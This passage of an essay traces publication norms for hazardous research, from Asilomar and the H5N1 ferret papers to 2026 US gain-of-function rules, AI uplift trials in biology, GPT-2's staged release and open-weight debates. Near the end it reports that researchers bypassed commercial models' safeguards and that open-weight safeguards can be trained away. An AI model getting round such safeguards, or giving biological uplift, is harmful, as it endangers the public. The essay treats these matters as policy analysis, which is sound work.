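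About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier work, and to keep postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines have lasted half a century, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

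Asilomar dealt with accidents, and its organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. A treaty banning biological weapons had opened for signature in 1972, but few participants can have known that the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly expanding its weapons programme to use the new techniques. Leaving out misuse made agreement easier, because openness helps to prevent accidents by letting laboratories learn of dangers and avoid them. So Asilomar gave biologists a precedent for delaying experiments but no rule about what to publish.

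### Mousepox, the journal editors and the Fink report

The question of whether to publish came up in 2001, when Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus far deadlier than the original. They had altered the virus to make a contraceptive vaccine that would control plagues of mice, but it killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers could see that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. The researchers consulted officials before publishing and said afterwards that they had wanted to warn people.

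Two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, replied in the same journal that anyone who knew the earlier literature could have predicted the result. If so, counterfactual possession was high and the paper gave away little. But few people had read that literature with weapons in mind, so the worldwide newspaper coverage was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. In February 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They accepted that a paper's potential for harm might outweigh its benefits, in which case the editor should ask for changes or refuse to publish it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. An editor cannot do both when the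 harmful details are the ones needed to repeat the work, and the statement included no test for choosing. About a decade later, Patrone, Resnik and Chin surveyed life-science editors and found that fewer than a tenth had a written policy on dual-use research.

Editors also see a manuscript only after its authors have done the work, told colleagues about it and perhaps presented it at a conference. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before they start. It proposed that the local committees already enforcing NIH's DNA guidelines do the first check, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. The report also led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts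 that could give advice but not forbid anything.

### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people then known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two groups with NIH funding made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*. Both argued that the work showed H5N1 could cause a pandemic and would tell health officials which changes to watch for in wild viruses.

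The US government asked the NSABB to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government then asked the authors and journals to do this. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was willing to consider it if the government produced a plan for giving the full paper to every responsible scientist who needed it.

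Nobody could produce a workable system for sharing the results only with responsible flu researchers and health officials. Someone would have had to decide who counted as responsible. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied the virus samples, and only months earlier they had negotiated an agreement at the World Health Organization (WHO) on what they would get in return. Denying some of them the results would have put that agreement at risk.

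American law had no suitable category either. Under NSDD-189, the government could classify research or leave it unrestricted, and it could hardly classify a paper written in Rotterdam. Export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, so a paper restricted to approved readers could lose the exemption and need a licence to cross a border. A copy in a government office might also be open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Hundreds of readers would probably not have kept the paper secret for long, especially as Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

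In February 2012 about twenty people, many of them flu researchers, met at the WHO's invitation and concluded that nobody could set up controlled access quickly. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

The board had new information. Fouchier had earlier told a journalist that his virus was probably among the most dangerous anyone could make, but his revised paper made clear that it had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials also gave a confidential briefing on the risks and on how the results might help surveillance. The majority concluded that neither revised paper would immediately enable someone to do harm. The members also had fewer options than before. In December they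 could recommend publishing part of each paper, but by March they were in effect choosing between full publication and none.

Board members found Kawaoka's paper easier to approve because his virus was milder, was further from the strains circulating in birds, and could be stopped with an existing vaccine. The six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper thought it still gave too much direct help to anyone who wanted to make a dangerous virus. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to favour publication. Outsiders cannot easily assess his complaint because part of the evidence was secret.

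The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused them, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because misuse was always unlikely in any one year.

The flu researchers had meanwhile stopped their own experiments, as Berg's colleagues had in 1974. In January 2012 they announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes new American rules that came out the month after the pause ended.

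### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The day before the board's second meeting, the government told its agencies to review the risky pathogen research they funded. In 2014 it gave universities their own duties and paused funding for some experiments that might make flu and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and set up a separate review for such work. These policies dealt mostly with what scientists could do with federal money, and publication became one item in a risk plan that a laboratory had to write in advance.

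The COVID-19 pandemic, and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, prompted a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy would require special review for more studies, though fewer than an earlier draft would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report in *The New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

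COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to prepare for the policy to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other scientists thought its wording was vague enough to stop fairly safe and useful studies, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that week.

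The order allowed 120 days for writing a replacement, but officials took more than a year. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for any experiment that aims to produce one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that most of the seven go back to the Fink report. Fink's committee wanted such experiments reviewed, whereas the new policy bars agencies from funding them. Work that only might lead to one of the outcomes can go ahead if a new independent panel agrees.

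The policy changes little about publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. This is barely more than the editors promised in 2003. However, the policy's definition of negative consequences includes information hazards, a term from Bostrom. Officials could therefore decide, before there was anything to publish, that an experiment should lose its funding because of what the resulting paper would reveal.

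Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban also does not apply to privately funded research of this kind, but universities that receive federal funds must report it every year.

In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as possibly dangerous would stay paused until the agency had its own rules. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up review bodies. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies publish their guidance and the review system exists.

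ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, fears that the broad categories will hold back work on infectious disease. Its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". That seems right, because some of the seven outcomes, such as a change in which species a virus can infect, could cover a good deal of ordinary virology. How much research the policy restricts therefore depends almost entirely on how officials judge the consequences for society.

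### Publishing a warning to stop the work

A footnote in the 2026 policy adds creating mirror organisms to the banned research. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that it might have few natural predators. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support attempts to make one.

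Some of the authors had been interested in making mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a grant to work toward this and gave it up. Szilard had asked physicists to continue their research but keep the results private, whereas the mirror-life authors wanted everyone to know the danger so that nobody would do the research.

The warning about mirror bacteria could have given a hostile government a new idea, but the authors published it anyway. There were good reasons to accept that risk. Making a mirror bacterium would require years of work by several specialised laboratories, so an attacker who read the article could not do much with it soon. The most likely readers were the scientists who might have built one by accident or out of curiosity. They had little to lose by stopping, because mirror molecules can be useful in medicine without anyone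 making a living mirror cell. Keeping the danger secret would also have become harder as more groups came closer to making one.

None of these reasons applied so well to the flu papers, whose authors had already done the experiments. The American funding ban came nineteen months after the mirror-life warning, which was quick compared with the most of a decade it took the field to write rules about flu. The ban was also easy to impose, since hardly anyone had a career or a product that depended on mirror bacteria. Researchers who work on mirror molecules, however, worry that restrictions will spread to their work, and people still disagree about where to draw the line.

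### What a paper leaves out

People arguing over the flu papers assumed that a reader with the full text could repeat the work. Sociologists of science have doubted this since the 1970s. They point to tacit knowledge, the skill that a paper does not convey. Shevlane and Dafoe also allow for tacit knowledge, but the sociologists believe it matters more than most people worried about publication think.

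The British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported finding nobody who had built a working one from published papers alone. Every successful group had visited, telephoned or hired from a laboratory that already had one, and some groups with such contacts still failed. People who had built working lasers often could not say which details mattered, because they had not noticed them. Some also told visitors only what they asked about, much like the solitariness Mitroff found among the moon scientists.

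Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same case for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them that newcomers had to work beside experienced colleagues for years before anyone trusted their judgement. Most countries that built a bomb after 1945 took longer than the Manhattan Project had, although they knew it was possible and had far more to read. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing and testing weapons, the skill could fade as designers retired, and the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb.

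The slow programmes are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of those countries had less money than wartime America, and often less urgency. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that experts thought would work. They never had to build it, so the experiment shows how far trained physicists can get with a design by reading, but not how much of the remaining work depends on tacit knowledge.

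In biology, the evidence on how much a paper gives away comes largely from past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She describes a plant in Kazakhstan that had written instructions for an agent already produced at other Soviet sites, but still needed about five years and experienced staff from those sites to produce it. She also found that secrecy slowed such programmes, because scientists in separate parts of a programme could not learn from each other's mistakes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks killed nobody, and it turned to a chemical weapon. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines a 2002 experiment in which scientists assembled a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.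 She found that the experiment depended on techniques that the laboratory had refined over many years and that other experienced scientists had trouble reproducing, although commentators had taken it to mean that anyone could now do the same.

These studies show that a paper seldom lets a stranger repeat the work quickly, but not that it is harmless. An attacker may already have the skill or may hire someone who does. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an experienced scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before any trial. The work can also become easier over time. Collins studied the laser when it was a year or two old, but manufacturers later sold such lasers ready-made, so their customers did not need to know how to build one.

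### Kits, services and AI assistance

Much of laboratory biology has changed in a similar way. Companies sell kits that replace steps researchers once had to learn from a colleague, and other companies make DNA to order or run experiments for customers. A scientist who buys a kit or service for a step no longer needs the tacit knowledge that step used to require, so old failures are a poor guide to what a small group could do now. Vogel replies that kits also fail when unskilled people use them, and that someone still has to make all the steps work together.

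Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, complain that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think harmful work may need only the easier skills. As evidence that these are attainable, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

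The distinction is useful, but most of those people had teachers, as Collins would have predicted. Amateurs who taught themselves in community laboratories, whom Jia and colleagues also mention, are better evidence. The important question is whether an AI system can take the place of the teacher.

In the largest public trial of this, held in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks representing the skills needed to make a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

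The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the core tasks, the results were consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to a rise of about 2.6 times. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that they tracked, a larger share of the AI group also reached the step. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a video can show movements that are hard to put into words.

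The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that approved its publication, which is a conflict of interest in the sense used earlier. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI, so the funder had little room to influence the finding.

SecureBio and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that on one of the core tasks the models had often given wrong advice before anyone needed manual skill. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI used an approach in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer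 make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more benefit. Even with better advice, the whole group might not have reached a 41 per cent success rate, because those who found the right approach may also have been better in the laboratory.

AI clearly helps with written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, a survey and trial discussed below. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Britain's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making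 dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which fits poorly with the 2025 trial.

Other results are less alarming. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory pilot that found no evidence of a benefit but had only eight participants. The same paper reports a randomised trial with 527 teams, in which AI's help stayed below the threshold of concern overall and biology was the least worrying area. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such results directly, since some studies score written answers and others score laboratory work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside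 the trials.

It is also unclear how much a given benefit would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because most novices don't want to cause one and would face other obstacles if they did.

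The computer-based results may matter more to an editor than the laboratory ones. The NSABB first proposed publishing the flu papers' conclusions without their methods. That protects people only if readers cannot work out the methods themselves, and AI has helped most with tasks like working out missing details from the literature. Removing details would still delay a reader who lacks manual skill, but that reader would have struggled with the full paper too.

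Readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone probably gain the most from a full paper. One example is a graduate student who can do the laboratory work but would not have had the idea. The 2025 trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. GovAI recommends starting pilot studies of more expert users now, because trials with them will be much harder to design and run.

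## How have AI researchers decided what to release?

Readers of a biology paper must still learn the laboratory work before they can use its methods. A trained AI model takes much less work to use once a company publishes it, because it is a file that anyone with a suitable computer can run. AI researchers had their first long debate about whether to release such files in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2.

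### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model could write passages that stayed coherent for a page or more, though it often needed several tries and sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper, a version less than a tenth of the size, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

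OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

In May OpenAI adopted "staged release", publishing a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions, while watching for misuse. It published a version with 345 million parameters, partly because it thought many others could already train something similar, and gave the larger versions to partners who were studying the risks. It released a version about half the full size in August, along with a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and the full model in November. Other groups had published larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have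 one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

Researchers at Cornell, one of the partners, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the half-sized one 6.72 and the next smaller one 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, a group at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for extremist causes. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. It admitted that it could not know about every threat.

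OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but judged that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. To see why, suppose it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, and one article in a hundred is machine-written. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so most of the flagged articles would have been written by people.

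### The two students and the fake-news generator

By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's report. Some of them had also chosen a staged release. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs outright. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had no previous experience with language models and argued that if they could replicate the model, an overwhelming number of other people could too.

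That overstates what they showed. They had adapted code from another model, Grover, and kept most of its settings, which spared them much of the work. Google also paid for their computing, and few fraudsters would have had that support. Their replication is better evidence that one group's restraint achieves little once another group has published. It also had an unplanned benefit. OpenAI would not share its training data, so the students built a substitute, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

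Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to generate fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they found that a detector built from Grover could distinguish Grover's articles from human-written ones with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best other detectors. They concluded that defenders need strong generators and that researchers should therefore publish them.

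Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, explained the release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He argued first that the danger was limited, because Grover's articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would have to do a lot of work to make them convey the intended message. Second, Grover was easy to replicate, since the largest version cost only $35,000 to train and a serious adversary could afford something bigger. Third, researchers could not study attacks or defences properly without the weights.

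The last reason is the strongest, but it is a better argument for giving the weights to researchers than for giving them to everybody. At first the team published only the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied. Several months later Zellers and colleagues made the largest version public too, saying that others had since released large models and that little harm would follow. The claim about detection was also narrower than it sounds. Zellers noted that long articles are easier to detect than short passages, and the fake reviews and comments that worried OpenAI are usually short.

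### Was the caution publicity?

Many researchers suspected OpenAI of stirring up fear to get attention. The phrase "too dangerous to release" spread worldwide, although it does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation, and MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, questioning the fanfare. Zellers pointed out that OpenAI had let journalists try the most capable version, while researchers working on defences at first got only a demonstration of a weaker one.

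On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers can sustain progress only if they consider how people might misuse what they release. OpenAI also gave outsiders the larger models to test, published a detector, and reported that it had found little misuse, which made its original warning look less impressive. A publicity stunt would not have required these steps. OpenAI probably wanted both the attention and the delay.

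EFF, the digital-rights group, thought a debate about convincing machine-written text was important, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. That criticism applies whatever OpenAI's motives were. In February 2019 readers had some samples and OpenAI's claims, but they could not test how easily someone could use the full model for fraud, so they could not judge whether withholding it made sense.

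### An analogy that both sides borrowed

People on both sides of this argument used the language of computer security. In that field, "responsible disclosure" meant telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made one of the more careful cases for release. Zellers defended Grover as threat modelling, the study of attacks an adversary might use. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, and that OpenAI's delay of several months was therefore too long.

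Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI on the grounds that language models like its own were not dangerous. When his team later published a similar model, he said that such models were dangerous and should therefore be made available so that researchers could guard against misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe object that these phrases imply, among other things, that somebody can repair the flaw. Nobody could patch the weakness that GPT-2 might be used to exploit, which was people's willingness to believe fluent writing. OpenAI's delay gave people time to think and to build detectors, but no vendor was using that time to fix anything. Gokaslan's month was no better a standard, for the same reason.

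Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is especially likely to cause this kind of trouble because it does things that people normally do, such as speaking, writing and playing poker. It can therefore take a person's place where others expect to deal with one. The habits it exploits are useful and hard to give up. Some researchers proposed warning the public that text might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden, and that people who learn to distrust fake news may come to distrust true news as well. Letting users decide for themselves does not help those who have no good options.

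They also doubted that detection would solve the problem. Grover's makers used their detector to filter its articles and kept the ones that got through. Those articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering, which is a reason not to publish it. OpenAI acknowledged this risk when it published its own detector. A detector that works in a laboratory may also be too expensive or intrusive to use, as with the cloned voice on the telephone.

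Finally, the defenders were often large companies. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on fighting misuse, so it was more likely than most attackers to discover a new technique on its own. If it had already done so, publication would mainly help attackers. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

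### How the verdict has held up

GPT-2 is poor evidence for them. As far as anyone knows it did little harm, and the flood of machine-written propaganda that OpenAI feared did not arrive anywhere near as soon as expected. Clark (2024), who helped announce the model, looked back on the episode in *Import AI 375*. He still thinks that well-founded forecasts of harm tend to come true eventually, but says the field has a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. Willison (2024), who quotes this passage in *GPT-2 five years later*, adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, compared with the students' $50,000. Withholding a model of a given ability therefore delays others by a few years at most.

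The doubts about detection seem to have held up better. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool for spotting machine-written text, which caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The argument about social habits has held up too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Companies have responded by changing their procedures, for instance by requiring a second check before a large payment, and each company has to do this for itself. But it is hard to say how much published research contributed to such frauds, since criminals can also use commercial products.

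Shevlane and Dafoe did not foresee how much AI would matter in computer security. Models now find large numbers of software flaws, and the old advantages of disclosure partly apply there because somebody owns the code and can repair it. Whether publication helps therefore depends more on what an attacker would use the model against than on whether the research counts as AI. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework implies this, since it separates digital systems, which are the easiest to patch, from physical and social ones.

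Nobody has tested the claim that publication does net damage in a "significant fraction" of cases. Testing it would be difficult, because a researcher would have to count both the harms that followed from papers and the harms that papers prevented. The comparison with computer security is easier to defend, though it is weaker now that so many AI risks involve software.

### What the conferences asked for

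GPT-2 prompted AI researchers to discuss publication norms, but the rules that followed were mostly about what authors should write. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, good and bad. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of this statement, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. A year later the conference replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors reported, among many other things, whether they had discussed possible harms. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the 2020 statements, concluded that authors had needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

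The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, published six recommendations in May 2021. It asked researchers to say more about their work, including how people might misuse it. It asked laboratories to consider the consequences earlier and to praise colleagues who point out dangers. It also asked conferences to make discussion of consequences part of peer review, and to set up a separate process for papers that seemed risky. Earlier review makes sense for the same reason as in biology, where the Fink report had recommended it. But the recommendations set no threshold at which a laboratory should withhold a model, and nobody could enforce them.

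Computer-security conferences have gone further, and *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives some idea of the practices their rules will have to change. Its 2026 revision audits 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, usually to test a system's defences. Thirty-one papers acknowledged that somebody could misuse the agent. Only eight, including one that did not mention misuse, reported a specific countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

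The researchers were much more careful about their own laboratories. Forty-nine papers described precautions against the agent causing damage during the experiment. Twenty-one released the source code, and another six printed the instructions that made a model attack. In nine, the researchers deliberately bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, and none of these papers reported telling the company that made the model, although security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software normally tell its maker.

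The study counts only the precautions that papers report, so it may understate what researchers did. Twenty-three papers do not mention releasing their code, and some of those researchers may have kept it private for safety. A very generous reading, which counts every such omission as a precaution, along with generic advice such as keeping systems up to date, raises the total from eight to 38. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI researchers are more careless than others who build offensive tools.

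Most of the papers appeared before the rules became stricter. For 2026, all six conferences that Happe and Cito examined reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. Two of them, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, also require a separate ethics section, which only 20 of the 54 papers had. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist, because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing a danger without reducing it. That seems likely, though USENIX requires authors to list either their mitigations or the risks they have left unmitigated, which may at least prompt those with no mitigations to consider some.

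### Structured access and open weights

In June 2020, while the conferences were revising their forms, OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, only through its own servers. Customers sent in text and got text back, and the weights stayed with the company. In a 2022 paper Toby Shevlane called this *structured access*, meaning that a developer lets people interact with a model but controls what they can do with it and keeps them from copying it. The developer can watch for misuse, block a customer, or change the rules when a new danger appears, none of which is possible once it has published the weights.

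OpenAI said it made the change because selling access would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse. The arrangement serves both a commercial and a protective purpose.

Zellers objected to this idea in 2019, before it had a name. He thought that a controlled environment would either fail to stop malicious users or get in the way of people studying defences. Both have happened to some extent. The nine papers that got round safeguards show that control is imperfect, and researchers cannot examine a model's inner workings through a company's text box. But he treated these failures as decisive, when even imperfect controls may stop less skilled attackers.

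Other developers continued to publish weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, much as the Grover team had, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. That July Meta published the next version openly. Supporters of open weights say that they let small companies and universities build on the best work, keep a few firms from controlling the technology, and allow people to use a model without sending private data to its maker. Critics answer that anyone can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, and that developers can't withdraw weights once other people have copied them.

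In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their *marginal risk*, meaning how much they add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as search engines. Under their framework, an assessment should identify a specific threat, establish how large it already is and what defences exist, provide evidence that open models make it worse, and consider how hard the new danger would be to defend against. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps, so the evidence could not show whether open models added much risk. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration made a similar comparison that summer and recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being.

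The test is useful against vague alarm, because a study showing that a model will explain something dangerous proves little if the first page of search results explains it too. OpenAI used the same approach when it published weights again in August 2025. Before the release, it trained the model to be as dangerous in biology and cybersecurity as the company could make it, and found that the result added only slightly to what existing open models could do in biology.

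However, the test depends on the starting point, which moves with every release. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the full GPT-2, the model's credibility score was 0.19 higher than that of the half-sized version, which looked negligible, but 0.84 higher than that of the next version down. Researchers who compare each model only with the one before it can approve a long series of small steps without ever considering their combined effect. The Grover team used the same reasoning for its later release, citing other people's models as evidence that one more would do little harm.

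Shevlane and Dafoe would reject this reasoning, because they ask what the whole field should do, and that question applies even when a paper adds only a little to existing work. Their approach is too strict for a single decision, since keeping a model private protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers. But their question is the right one for a government or an industry body setting a rule, because a rule can affect the whole series of releases. The marginal-risk test suits a laboratory with one model to release, but people should be wary when someone uses it to argue that no rule is needed.

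### Security by obscurity

The best general case for openness comes from computer security, which the GPT-2 debate also drew on. Hall and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the machine. They grant that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but owners who rely on secrecy become overconfident, and outsiders can't find their mistakes. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and publishing it teaches other designers what to avoid.

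They think AI developers could learn from security researchers, who write down what a system does not protect against, while AI researchers tend to describe only what their models can do. Security researchers also invite strangers to look for faults and treat the results as a contribution. They also argue that somebody independent must be able to inspect systems that the public has to rely on but cannot understand or avoid, such as online banking or software that helps a court set bail. They don't ask developers to publish everything. They point out that the security community usually prefers a delay before publishing an attack, and that open code is safer only if people read it and its maintainers fix the faults those readers find.

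All of this is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine AI systems, but a much weaker one for giving everyone the weights. Kerckhoffs was writing about a system that an enemy wants to break into, where openness helps the designers learn its weaknesses. In the GPT-2 debate, people worried about a model that an attacker would use against somebody else. Publishing the design of a lock may lead to better locks, but that doesn't mean publishing a tool for opening other people's locks will too. An AI system that makes decisions about people resembles the lock, and secrecy about how it works deserves the suspicion that Hall and colleagues direct at it. A model that can write fraudulent letters or find flaws in other people's software is closer to the tool.

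### Claude Mythos Preview

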